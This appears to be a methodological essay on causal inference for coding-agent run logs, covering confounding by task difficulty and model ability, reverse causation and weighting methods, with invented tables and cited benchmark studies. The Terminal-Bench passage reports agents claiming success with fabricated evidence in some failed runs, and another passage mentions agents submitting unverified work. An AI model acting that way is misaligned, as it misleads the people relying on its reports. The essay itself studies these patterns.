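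Cornfield also showed that when a disease is rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, which is how many times as likely exposed people are to have the disease as unexposed people. Failure isn't rare among agents, so this approximation doesn't work for them. In the invented table, runs with tests failed 3.0 times as often as runs without them, but their odds of failure were 5.3 times as high. A researcher who has every run can calculate the success rates directly.

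The case-control approach is more useful when someone has to read runs by hand. Suppose that a researcher reads 100 successes and 100 failures from the invented set, and finds tests in 31 of the first and 71 of the second. Among the runs with tests, 31 of 102 succeeded, but this figure depends on the decision to read equal numbers. If the researcher also knows that 67.4% of all runs succeeded, a formula that Cornfield gives, which is Bayes' rule in another form, recovers the success rate with tests:

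(0.31 × 0.674) / (0.31 × 0.674 + 0.71 × 0.326) ≈ 47%.

Such studies are weak evidence of causation because they do not randomise exposure. Pearce (2011), in *What does the odds ratio estimate in a case-control study?*, advises researchers to design first the randomised trial they would really like to do, then the study that follows the same people forward without randomising their exposure, and only then the corresponding case-control study. The second design already lacks the trial's protection against confounding, before anyone has sorted people by outcome. If coin flips had decided which of the 1,000 runs included tests, finding tests in 31% of successes and 71% of failures would be strong evidence that testing does harm.

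Even with coin flips, the odds ratio for a whole population can differ from the odds ratio in every part of it. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and testing raises the success rate from 80% to 90% on easy tasks and from 10% to 20% on hard ones. The odds ratio is 2.25 for each kind of task. For all tasks together, the success rate rises from 45% to 55%, and the odds ratio is only 1.49. The odds ratio is therefore called *noncollapsible*, and the discrepancy can occur without any confounding. In an overview of confounding, Greenland, Robins and Pearl stress the importance of distinguishing the two problems. The difference in success rates avoids this complication, since it is 10 points on easy tasks, on hard tasks and overall.

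### Large gaps, large samples and small p-values

A gap as large as 35 points does limit the possible explanations. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, describes the classic result, the *Cornfield inequalities*. If a confounder is fully responsible for an association, its own associations with the exposure and with the outcome must each be at least as strong as that association, measured as risk ratios. Cornfield and colleagues used this argument in 1959 against the statistician Ronald Fisher, who had suggested that the link between smoking and lung cancer was not causal. *The impossible confounder* uses a related inequality to calculate how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to COVID-19 to explain the vaccines' apparent effectiveness, given how much more common the factor was among vaccinated people.

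In the invented table, runs with tests failed 3.0 times as often as runs without them. To explain all of this gap, a confounder would have to be at least 3.0 times as common in runs with tests, and runs that had it would have to fail at least 3.0 times as often as runs that didn't. A wrong first patch passes both thresholds in the example where testing helps, because it is 5.1 times as common in runs with tests and makes failure at least 14 times as likely. In DeepSeek's real data, runs without a test file failed only 1.6 times as often as runs with one, so both thresholds drop to 1.6. An unclear issue text could plausibly be that strong a confounder.

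So a large gap supports a causal conclusion only together with an argument, based on knowledge of how the agents work, that no sufficiently strong confounder exists. *Epidemiological Principles in Claims of Causality* quotes the rule that "a strong association is neither necessary nor sufficient for causality". The 35-point gap between agents that testing helps, and the missing gap when those agents test more often after a sound patch, illustrate both parts of this rule.

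A larger sample would make the four shares more precise, but even a million runs in the same proportions would be consistent with any effect between −69 and +31 points. Pearl (2009) writes in *Causal inference in statistics* that the starting beliefs some statistical methods require about the quantities they estimate usually matter less as data accumulate, but the influence of causal assumptions "remains substantial regardless of sample size".

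A small p-value cannot show that an association is an effect, because it makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not rule out confounding. Ding's textbook gives an example from graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The six largest departments together admitted 44.5% of the men who applied and 30.4% of the women, a difference with a p-value of about 10⁻²¹. Within departments, the gaps were mostly small and not statistically significant, and the one significant gap favoured women. Women had more often applied to departments that admitted few people. They made up 12% of the applicants to a department that admitted 64% of its applicants, and 48% of the applicants to one that admitted 6%. The overall difference was real, but it was poor evidence of how any department treated the women who applied.

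A better objection is that researchers have the complete records of the runs, which contain much more than the four counts. Suppose a researcher could run the benchmark's hidden tests on every agent's first patch and learn which patches were sound. In the example where testing helps, the success rate would be the same with and without testing when the first patch was sound, and 20 points higher with testing when it was wrong. Weighting these differences by the shares of sound and wrong patches, 60% and 40%, gives the correct effect of 8 points.

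This works because nothing else in the example influences both testing and success. In real runs, agents may also be more likely to test when the issue includes code that reproduces the bug, or when they already understand the cause. Even among runs with equally sound first patches, those with tests could therefore have had a better or worse chance of success from the start. The researcher can measure more of these factors and compare runs that share them, but can't tell from the records whether the list is complete. Pearl writes that behind every causal conclusion there is "some causal assumption that is not testable in observational studies".

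## Task difficulty and model ability as common causes

Task difficulty and model ability vary in almost any large collection of agent runs, and both are confounders. They affect how often agents succeed, and they can also affect what agents do during a run.

Hard tasks change behaviour because they take more work. *Last Step Matters* (2026) counts how often agents switch from one path to another, with tasks grouped by success rate over eight attempts. Agents switched at least once in 64.1% of runs on easy tasks, 86.4% on medium ones and 95.0% on hard ones. Switching would therefore be more common in failed runs even if it never caused a failure. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, ran six agents on 2,487 tasks. All six failed more often on tasks where the developers' fix spanned more directories, or changed code that had more dependencies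 and more recent changes. Such tasks probably also require more searching, whichever agent attempts them.

Stronger models also work differently, but the direction of the difference is hard to predict. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compares successive models on the same 110 tasks with the same scaffold. GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 actions per run and the later GPT-5.6 Sol only 12.8, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 33.2 and Opus 5 averaged 47.6. Because such habits vary with the model, they can be correlated with success without causing it.

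### The length of failed runs

The best-studied example is the number of steps in a run. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) introduced an early scaffold for repairing software and remarked that agents "succeed quickly and fail slowly". With GPT-4 Turbo, which resolved 12.5% of the full SWE-bench, successful runs took a median of 12 steps and unsuccessful ones a mean of 21. Comparing a median with a mean probably exaggerates the gap, since a few very long runs can raise a mean.

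Yang and colleagues also found that 93% of resolved runs finished within the $4 cost limit, compared with 69% of all runs. So runs within the limit succeeded about six times as often as runs that reached it. Partly for this reason, they suspected that a larger budget would not help much. But runs on hard tasks are more likely to reach the limit, and the records can't show how the runs that reached it would have gone with more money.

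*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in three later agents on two subsets of SWE-bench. Failed runs were longer than successful ones in all six comparisons, by 12.6% to 82.5%. The smallest gap was for SWE-agent on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite (178 steps in failed runs and 158 in successful ones), and the largest was for OpenHands, another scaffold, on SWE-bench Verified (99 and 54). These numbers are high because the study counts the agent's reasoning, its action and the result as separate steps.

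Majgaonkar and colleagues did not adjust for task difficulty. They suggested that stopping runs early could save computation on failing attempts. It may, but a step limit would also stop some slow runs that would have succeeded. SWE-agent's longest successful run on SWE-bench Lite took 537 steps, compared with 351 for its longest failure.

### The same comparison made two ways

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) tested whether the pattern persists when researchers hold difficulty constant. The study used 9,374 public runs on SWE-bench Verified by 19 agents, built from 14 models and 8 scaffolds. The agents ranged from SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus, which resolved 15.1% of the tasks, to Sonar with Claude Opus 4.5, which resolved 79.2%. Stronger models have come out since. Almost every agent attempted all 500 tasks, so the researchers could hold either the agent or the task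 fixed.

For all 19 agents, failed runs were longer than the same agent's resolved runs, by between 14.0% (OpenHands with GPT-5) and 111.9% (SWE-agent with LM-32B).

The researchers held the task fixed and compared the agents that resolved it with the agents that failed it. This requires a *contested task*, one that some of the agents solve and others do not. Of the tasks, 29 were solved by all 19 agents and 55 by none, which left 416 contested tasks. For each of these, the researchers averaged the length of the resolved runs and of the failed runs. This time the resolved runs were longer, at 44.0 steps compared with 39.6, and they were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks. The 10.0% difference reported in the paper is how much shorter the failed runs were, which makes the resolved runs 11.1% longer.

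Comparing a single agent's successes and failures rules out differences in ability as an explanation for the gap, but the failures come disproportionately from hard tasks. All 19 agents took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, so we would expect their failures to be longer. Comparing different agents on the same task rules out task difficulty, but the successes then come disproportionately from strong agents. If the strong agents in the sample tend to take more steps, successes will be longer. Some strong agents do take more steps. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet took a median of 56 steps with SWE-agent, where it resolved 66.6% of tasks, and 60 with OpenHands, where it resolved 70.4%.

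Mehtiyev and Assunção seem right to conclude that length is an ambiguous sign of failure. The comparison within tasks is not the corrected answer, and it does not justify telling agents to take more steps.

### An example in which length has no effect

Both results can appear even when run length has no effect on success, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a strong and a weak agent each make 100 runs on easy tasks and 100 on hard ones. Each agent's runs on the same kind of task all have the same length, and forcing an agent to take more or fewer steps would not change its chance of success.

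| Agent | Tasks | Steps per run | Resolved | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | easy | 30 | 95 | 5 |
| Strong | hard | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Weak | easy | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Weak | hard | 40 | 10 | 90 |

The strong agent has 95 successes of 30 steps and 50 of 50 steps, so its successes average

(95 × 30 + 50 × 50) / 145 = 36.9 steps.

Its failures average 48.2 steps, because 50 of the 55 come from hard tasks. On hard tasks, the resolved runs of both agents together average 48.3 steps, because the strong agent made 50 of the 60. The failed runs average 43.6, because the weak agent made 90 of the 140. The four possible comparisons are:

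| Held fixed | Resolved runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 36.9 | 48.2 |
| Weak agent | 22.9 | 33.8 |
| Easy tasks | 26.1 | 21.1 |
| Hard tasks | 48.3 | 43.6 |

Failed runs are longer than successful ones within each agent but shorter within each kind of task, as in the real data. Length could still affect success in the real data, in either direction, but the reversal is not evidence that it does.

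The result for fixed tasks also depends on how many steps each agent in the sample tends to take. Suppose the strong agent takes 20 steps on easy tasks and 40 on hard ones, while the weak agent takes 30 and 50, with the same success rates as before. Resolved runs on hard tasks now average 41.7 steps and failed ones 46.4, so failures are longer again. This could easily happen with real agents. If most models in a sample solve more tasks in fewer actions than their predecessors, the result could be the opposite of Mehtiyev and Assunção's, even on the same tasks.

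Looking only at successful runs doesn't solve the problem, because agents succeed on different tasks. In the example, hard tasks account for 34% of the strong agent's successes and 14% of the weak agent's. Shayanfar and colleagues had the same problem when they compared agents' patches with the developers' fixes. Among resolved runs, the share of patches that changed roughly as many files as the developers did rose from 17% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41% for Sonnet 4.6 and 54% for Opus 4.6. They warn that this comparison can't show that a larger model writes a smaller patch for a given task, since each model resolved a different set of tasks.

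### Reading first and checking more

Because length depends so much on difficulty, Mehtiyev and Assunção looked for behaviours that don't. They report three rank correlations across the 19 agents, on a scale from −1 for opposite orderings to +1 for identical ones. Agents that waited longer before their first edit resolved more tasks (+0.68), as did agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation, such as running tests (+0.50). Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing resolved fewer (−0.78).

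The paper concludes that agents succeed more often if they gather context before editing and put effort into validation. This is a fair description of the 19 agents, but it doesn't show what any one of them would gain by changing, because each point in the correlation is a whole agent. SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately and resolved 15.1% of tasks, while agents with Claude Opus 4.5 read for about nine steps first and resolved more than 78%. The two models also differ in many other ways, which instructing Claude 3 Opus to read for nine steps first would not change.

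In one of the paper's examples, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4, both using SWE-agent, tried to fix a Django bug that needs a one-line change. Claude took 37 actions: it read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, checked it several times and succeeded. GPT-4 took 36 actions: it found the right file, made edits that produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed. Running the tests might have helped GPT-4, but it had already seen 28 error messages without producing a working fix. A model that struggles to write valid code will probably both validate less and fail more.

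The paper's later findings strengthen this objection. Mehtiyev and Assunção report that the model is the main driver of both outcome and behaviour, which is close to the definition of a confounder. Across six models in SWE-agent, the share of tasks resolved varied by 51.5 percentage points. When SWE-agent and OpenHands both used Claude 4 Sonnet, their results differed by only 3.8 points. They also performed similar amounts of validation (18.2 and 20.0 actions per run), although OpenHands' instructions are 16 times as long and prescribe an eight-phase workflow.

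Mehtiyev and Assunção also show that these habits barely change with the size of the fix. Among the six agents they plot, the strong ones spent 35–37% of their steps on validation for small and large fixes alike, and the weak ones spent 12–19%. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation for the correlations but does not rule out ability. The size of the fix is also only a rough measure of difficulty.

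It also weakens one of their proposals, to watch the first ten steps for early editing and flag runs that are unlikely to succeed. If an agent opens almost every task in the same way, the monitor will mostly detect weak agents, as failure alarms for coding agents can do. Detecting weak agents can be enough to produce a respectable score. *DARE* (Lee, Jung and Nam, 2026) cites a calculation by Krsteski and Meyer in which predictions of success reached an AUROC of 0.715 from differences in agents' ability alone, with every task given the same difficulty.

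The sample of 19 agents is also small. A rough calculation that treats the agents as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.78 for the validation correlation. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because SWE-agent and OpenHands account for 12 of the agents and several agents share a model. One agent is a clear exception to the correlation. Trae with the model Doubao spent 0.1% of its steps on validation and resolved 78.5% of tasks, while Sonar with Claude Opus 4.5 spent 39.3% and resolved 79.2%. Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a sufficiently strong model can do without validation. Alternatively, their software may have missed the way Trae checks its work, because it recognises validation by patterns in the recorded commands.

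They acknowledge several of these limits. Their data are observational, so differences in tools and instructions may still confound the comparisons. The runs also took place at different times. With only one run per agent and task, they can't measure how much the results vary by chance. Which tasks count as contested also depends on the agents in the sample.

Majgaonkar and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from only three agents. SWE-agent had the longest successful runs and the smallest gap between successes and failures, so they suggested that working in many small steps may prevent catastrophic failures. But the agents also used different models, which could explain the result.

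### Measuring difficulty

Comparing runs of the same task controls for difficulty without measuring it. But researchers with only one run per task from a single agent have to compare different tasks, so they need to measure how hard each one is. Researchers have used human estimates, properties of the correct fix and the success rates of other agents.

The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified estimated how long each task would take a person. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that, on average, each doubling of the time people take on a task adds about the same amount to its difficulty for AI.

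For individual tasks, the estimates can be badly wrong. Mehtiyev and Assunção list 12 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, although the developers' fix changed at most ten lines in one file. Human reviewers had estimated that four of these tasks would take under 15 minutes and the other eight under an hour. In one, the plotting library Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution every time a user saves and reloads it on certain screens. The developers fixed this in three lines by saving the original resolution. The best agent found the right file but tried to prevent the doubling in four other files that handle display. The researchers judged that agents had made this sort of mistake in ten of the 12 tasks, by repairing a symptom or choosing the wrong scope. Faulty hidden tests, like those OpenAI found in its audit, might explain why no agent solved some of the 12.

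The developers' fix exists before any agent starts, so the agent's behaviour can't affect its size. This is an advantage when using fix size to measure difficulty. The size of the agent's own patch is a post-treatment variable, so it is not a safe substitute. But fix size is only moderately related to difficulty. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, its rank correlation with the share of agents that succeed is −0.38.

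*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) tests how well 54 properties of the fix, the repository and the issue text predict failure. It uses 45,769 tasks that one agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B in OpenHands, had attempted an average of about five times each. The best predictors of failure were the number of lines the fix deletes, the number of separate places it edits and the distance between those places. Repository size and structure also helped predict failure. The wording of the issue added almost nothing overall, though it helped more for tasks of medium difficulty.

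Al-Haque and Johnson's model used 54 task properties to predict whether the agent would solve a task at least once, with an AUROC of 0.863. But the same properties explained only 41% of the variation in the agent's success rate from task to task. Some of the rest is luck, since 17.7% of the tasks had both successes and failures across repeated runs, and some is probably difficulty that the properties don't capture. Al-Haque and Johnson also note that a simple fix can require complicated reasoning, and that different tasks might be hard for another agent.

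Other agents' results measure difficulty more directly. Lee and colleagues define a task's difficulty as the share of agents that fail it, and calculate this for SWE-bench Verified from 125 agents. To check whether the order of difficulty depends on the choice of agents, they divided the agents by developer, scaffold, date and performance, and ranked the 500 tasks separately for each group. The rankings from earlier and later agents had a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.89 between stronger and weaker agents, and 0.81 between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, where the groups were small. So the order of difficulty is fairly stable, but failure rates fall as agents improve.

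Ge and colleagues use *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each agent together:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher succeeds 73% of the time. The method is useful when agents have attempted different tasks, because it accounts for which agents produced each result. In its simplest form, it gives each task a single difficulty for all agents, so it can't represent a task that is easy for one model and hard for another of equal overall ability.

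However they adjust for task difficulty, researchers should calculate it from runs outside the comparison. Suppose an agent solves certain tasks only because it tests its work. If those successes count towards the difficulty score, the tasks will look easier, and adjusting for difficulty will remove part of the estimated benefit of testing.

### What a poor measure leaves behind

Adjusting for a rough measure of difficulty can leave most of the confounding in place. In the invented example, the strong agent's failures are 11.3 steps longer than its successes only because hard tasks take longer. Comparing its runs separately within the truly easy tasks and within the truly hard ones would reduce this gap to zero.

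Now suppose the researcher has only a difficulty label that is wrong for one task in five. The group labelled "easy" contains 80 runs on easy tasks and 20 on hard ones, and the group labelled "hard" contains the reverse.

| Label | Resolved runs | Failed runs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Easy" | 32.3 steps | 44.3 steps | 12.0 |
| "Hard" | 43.6 steps | 49.5 steps | 6.0 |

The average gap is still 9.0 steps, so adjusting for a label that is right 80% of the time has removed only about a fifth of the original gap. Among the tasks labelled "easy", the gap is larger than it was before the adjustment, because 10 of the 14 failures come from mislabelled hard tasks. A researcher who reported that failures remain longer "after controlling for difficulty" would be reporting a gap caused by errors in the label.

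Rough measures of ability, such as overall success rate, cause the same problem. Two agents with nearly equal success rates may solve different tasks, so comparing only such agents does not guarantee equal ability on any one task. Badertdinov and Golubev examined 60 pairs of agents in which both used the same scaffold and their success rates differed by at most one percentage point. Every pair still differed clearly on at least two of six measures of behaviour, such as the number of actions or how often the agent ran tests.

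## Behaviour that responds to trouble during a run

Task difficulty and model ability are confounders that exist before a run starts, but others arise only while the agent is working. An agent whose patch fails a test often searches the code again, edits again and reruns the test, while an agent whose first patch works has little reason to do so. Searching, retesting and reflecting may therefore be more common in failed runs even if they help, because agents do them in response to trouble that has already started.

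This is *reverse causation*: the failure leads to the behaviour instead of resulting from it. Strictly speaking, the benchmark's verdict comes after the behaviour, so it can't be the cause. The agent responds to the state of its work partway through the run, such as a faulty patch, and that state also affects the verdict. That is why testing could look harmful in the invented set of 1,000 runs even though it raised the success rate by 8 points.

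Reverse causation could explain why the agents that Chen and colleagues studied ran their own tests more often on tasks they failed. Among runs with test files, MiniMax M2 ran them 9.67 times per unresolved task and 7.14 times per resolved one, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran them 6.07 and 4.82 times. If agents were rerunning tests because the tests kept failing, we would expect a larger share of test commands to end in an error in unresolved runs. On average, 21.3% did in unresolved runs and 19.8% in resolved ones, a difference that is not statistically significant. For Claude, Gemini and Kimi, the share was lower in unresolved runs.

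This is only weak evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, because agents' tests print values far more often than they check conditions. A command can therefore print a wrong answer without ending in an error.

### Sicker patients receive more treatment

Medical researchers call the same problem *confounding by indication*. According to *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, it arises when the reason for prescribing a drug, such as the severity of a disease, is associated with the outcome. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, those who take it may die more often than those who don't, even if the drug helps them.

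*Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine* (Hernán, Brumback and Robins, 2000) analysed the records of 2,178 HIV-positive men. During the study, 1,296 of them started zidovudine, an early HIV drug, and 750 died. Men on the drug died at 3.6 times the rate of men not on it. But the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks, predicted both who would start the drug and who would die.

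Adjusting for each man's health at the start of the study reduced the ratio to 2.3, but this could not account for men who started the drug after their health declined later in the study. Using a weighting method to adjust for later changes in health as well reduced the ratio to 0.7 (95% interval 0.6 to 1.0), so the drug now appeared to prevent deaths.

Adjusting agent runs for task difficulty is like adjusting for the men's health at the start. It can't account for later problems, such as a bad edit at step 12 that leads the agent to run more tests.

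*Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* describes a partial remedy called an active comparator, in which patients on one drug are compared with patients on another drug for the same condition. Similarly, a researcher studying agents could look only at runs where a test has just failed, and compare those where the agent rereads the code with those where it immediately edits again. Every run would then have the same kind of trouble, though some of the underlying bugs might still be worse than others.

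### When failures begin

If a behaviour comes after the event that doomed a run, it is more likely to be a symptom of the failure. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this timing from runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks whose tests check only the final state of the machine. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each worked in three scaffolds. The 21 combinations of model and scaffold passed between 19% and 45% of the tasks. Stronger models have come out since.

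The analysis covers 610 successful runs and 1,184 failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for the runs, and two people then reviewed each failed run in full and settled the labels. They marked three points in every failed run:

| Point in a failed run | Meaning | Median step |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | the mistake that eventually decides the outcome | 7 |
| Lock-in | the point after which the agent never gets back on course | about 12 |
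| First visible sign | the first output that reveals the problem | about 16 |

The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in, the point after which the run could no longer recover, was one step. In 39% of failed runs, the error left no step in which to recover, but 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps after the error.

In one example, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository managed by Git, a program that tracks changes to files. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's directory failed without printing anything. GPT-5 continued as if the command had worked and began building in the wrong place. The reviewers put lock-in at step 6. The first error message came at step 23, when Git reported that the directory was not a repository.

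More than half of a typical failed run therefore comes after lock-in. If success was truly impossible by then, nothing the agent did afterwards can have caused the failure. Yet a researcher who counts behaviours over the whole run includes those steps. Zhao and colleagues sorted the failed runs by what the agent mainly did in them:

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Median steps remaining |
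|---|---|---|
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 9 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 21 |
| Stops almost immediately | 18% | 2 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 17 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 8 |

Checks, repairs and repetition could all be more common in failures because of these final stretches alone.

Fabrication is perhaps the clearest example. It occurred in 26% of failed runs, including those where it was not the main behaviour, and in 84% of cases it began at or after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it is a response to failure, not a cause. This seems right for most of these runs, although in the other 16% of cases fabrication began before lock-in.

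The reviewers identified the point of lock-in with hindsight, which weakens this argument. Zhao and colleagues state that they observed no recovery after it, not that recovery was impossible. An agent that spends 21 steps repairing the wrong problem may have failed partly because it never reconsidered its diagnosis, even though those repairs came after the decisive error and so could not have caused it. To learn whether a different continuation would have rescued the run, researchers would have to rerun the agent from that point.

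Hindsight also affects the study's findings on how agents respond to errors. Agents received visible error signals in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Before recovery became impossible, they responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. Zhao and colleagues infer that recovery depends less on whether an error is visible than on whether the agent acts on it. But a successful run has no lock-in, so the agent has the whole run to respond. In a failed run it has only the steps before lock-in, and the first visible sign often came after that point. Part of the 55-point gap probably reflects this difference in time. Responding to errors may still help, but the comparison can't show by how much.

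Zhao and colleagues also had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the beginnings of 600 runs without knowing how they ended and judge whether each had already locked in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it flagged at most 8.7% of failures before lock-in. A better monitor might flag more of them that early, but this result is what we would expect if the recognisable signs of failure were mostly consequences of it.

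### Reflection in the last three turns

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, built software that labels passages in an agent's thoughts and actions by type, such as planning, executing and reflecting (examining its own earlier work). They applied it to 16 resolved and 16 unresolved SWE-agent runs, producing 2,289 labels. In the last three turns, reflection made up 9.5% of the labels in unresolved runs and 2.8% in resolved runs. The 95% interval for the difference is 1.2 to 12.2 percentage points.

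Late reflection might do harm, for example if it leads an agent to abandon a good patch, or agents might reflect late because something has already gone wrong. Resolved and unresolved runs differed in when agents reflected, but not clearly in how often. Over the whole run, reflection made up 9.1% of the labels in unresolved runs and 9.8% in resolved ones.

Two of the runs that Gao and colleagues describe suggest why. In a resolved run of ten turns, the agent reflected in turns 6 and 7, while checking its fix. In an unresolved run of 16 turns, the agent reached two dead ends before finding the right file, and its reflection increased in turn 15. It noted that it should test the change, decided it couldn't because it had no running Django server, and submitted anyway. The trouble in this run came before the late reflection, which favours the second explanation.

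Measuring only the last three turns adds to the problem, because it compares different stages of the work. In a smooth run, those turns may consist of tidying up and submitting, while in a troubled run they may still include work on the bug. The result also can't be used as a live warning, since nobody knows which turns are the last three until the run is over.

Gao and colleagues label the comparison exploratory, and its other results are weaker. In four unresolved runs and one resolved run, agents recognised that they couldn't verify something and submitted anyway. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would arise about one time in three. This result depends on the most detailed labels, on which two people agreed for only 30% of passages. They agreed on 86% of the broad labels, which include reflecting.

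### More steps, more chances

A longer run gives every behaviour more chances to occur. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 5% chance of rereading a file, whatever the state of its work. The probability that it does so at least once in *n* steps is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 64% for 20 steps and 87% for 40. If successful runs take 20 steps and failed runs take 40, a researcher will find rereading in 64% of successes and 87% of failures. The gap appears even though rereading neither affects success nor responds to trouble. The search loops that Shu and colleagues found more often in failed runs may be partly a result of those runs' length.

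Dividing by the number of steps removes the gap in this example, because the rate is 5% in both groups. But it can create a gap for behaviours that occur a fixed number of times. If an agent always checks its patch once before submitting, the check makes up 5% of the steps in a 20-step successful run and 2.5% in a 40-step failed run. Final checks then look twice as common in successes, although the agent behaves identically. Rates per step also don't correct for reverse causation. If an agent tests in 10% of its steps until something goes wrong and in 30% afterwards, its failed runs will have the higher rate.

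A fixed early window, such as the first ten steps, gives every run that lasts that long the same number of chances to show a behaviour. It also leaves out most of the long final stretch of failed runs. Mehtiyev and Assunção used such a window to measure early editing. But half of the decisive errors Zhao and colleagues found had occurred by step 7, so even the first ten steps include some responses to trouble. Hard tasks and weak models can still affect both what happens in the window and how the run ends. An early window also can't be used to study final checks or anything else agents normally do late.

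### A test result as both cause and effect

Researchers can record the trouble and compare only runs that had the same amount of it. This can solve the problem for a single decision, but it fails when the agent makes several decisions and an earlier one influenced the trouble.

In another invented set of 1,000 runs, each agent can write an early test before it edits the code and a late test afterwards. In between, every agent runs the project's existing tests, which we call the halfway check.

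- A coin flip decides whether the agent writes an early test. The halfway check passes in 80% of runs with one and 40% of runs without.
- Agents write a late test 20% of the time if the check passed and 80% of the time if it failed.
- Runs that passed the check succeed 90% of the time, with or without a late test. Runs that failed it succeed 40% of the time with a late test and 20% without.

If every agent wrote both tests, the success rate would be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. If no agent wrote either, it would be 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20% = 48%. Writing both tests therefore raises the success rate by 32 points.

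In the records, 104 of the 160 runs with both tests succeed (65%), compared with 156 of the 220 runs with neither (71%). Agents mostly write late tests when their work is going badly, so a researcher who ignores the halfway check will conclude that testing lowers the success rate by 6 points.

Suppose the researcher adjusts for the check. Among runs that passed it, testing makes no difference, and among runs that failed it, testing adds 20 points. Since 60% of all runs passed, the average effect is 8 points. The adjustment removes the confounding of the late test, but it also removes the whole benefit of the early test, which helped by making the check more likely to pass.

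Adjustment has a second drawback. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that holding a result fixed can link its causes to one another. For example, a run may pass the halfway check because the agent wrote an early test or because the task is easy. Among the runs that passed, those without an early test are then more likely to involve easy tasks. Comparing them with the runs that had one can make early tests look harmful, even if the coin flip had made the two groups' tasks equally difficult at the start.

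*Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) describes a solution, the weighting method used for the zidovudine result. The researcher uses the halfway check to calculate how likely each run's actions were, given what had happened before each action, instead of holding the check fixed. Each run is then weighted by one divided by that probability. For a run with an early test, a passed check and a late test, the probability is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the run counts ten times.

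| Tests written | Halfway check | Runs | Resolved | Weight | Weighted runs | Weighted resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | passed | 80 | 72 | 10 | 800 | 720 |
| Both | failed | 80 | 32 | 2.5 | 200 | 80 |
| Neither | passed | 160 | 144 | 2.5 | 400 | 360 |
| Neither | failed | 60 | 12 | 10 | 600 | 120 |

The weighted success rates are 80% and 48%, which gives the correct effect of 32 points. The weights correct for the agents' tendency to write late tests after a failed check, but keep the early test's effect on whether the check passes. Robins also developed the *g-formula*, which instead predicts the results under each strategy, much like the calculations above that gave 80% and 48%.

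Both methods require the researcher to have measured everything that influences both the agent's choices and the outcome. This requirement is easier to meet for agents than for patients. A model's next action depends on its instructions, the conversation so far and random sampling. For a given model with fixed settings, the *prefix* (the run up to that step) therefore contains nearly everything that could have influenced the choice, unless the provider hides some of the model's reasoning. But hardly any two runs share a long prefix, so researchers have to reduce it to a few features, such as whether the last test passed, and may leave out one that influenced both the choice and the outcome.

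Weighting also requires that agents in every situation sometimes take each action. Robins and colleagues give the example of a factory where nobody who is off work is exposed to a chemical, so weighting cannot show what exposure would do to those people. An agent that always submits after a passed check creates the same problem. Rare actions are nearly as bad. GPT-5.2 wrote a test file in 12 of 500 runs, so each of those runs would count about 42 times on average, and a few lucky successes could decide the result. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) lists both confounding over time and this shortage of comparable cases among the open problems in estimating the effects of agents' actions. Randomising the action at a single step avoids the confounding, but the actions in ordinary archives were not randomised.

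### Runs that stop early or drop out

A limit on steps or cost can by itself create a link between a behaviour and success. Suppose 100 agents would all check their patch just before submitting, and the check has no effect. Twenty runs reach the limit before the check and fail. Of the 80 that finish, 60 succeed. The check then appears in all 60 successes but in only 20 of the 40 failures, because the other 20 failed runs ended before it.

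Step or cost limits can end many runs. *SWE-smith* (2025) examined SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model trained to repair software, on SWE-bench Verified. These limits ended more than half of its unresolved runs, often before it had changed any source code. In *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which extends the benchmark to other programming languages, agents often reached a limit of 50 rounds, sometimes without submitting anything. Current limits can be much looser, and runs in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) could last for 250 steps.

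The effect of a behaviour may also depend on the step limit. Writing tests takes steps, so it could lower the success rate when the limit is 50 steps and raise it when the limit is 250. Both would be real effects of testing under different conditions, so a study's estimand should include the limit.

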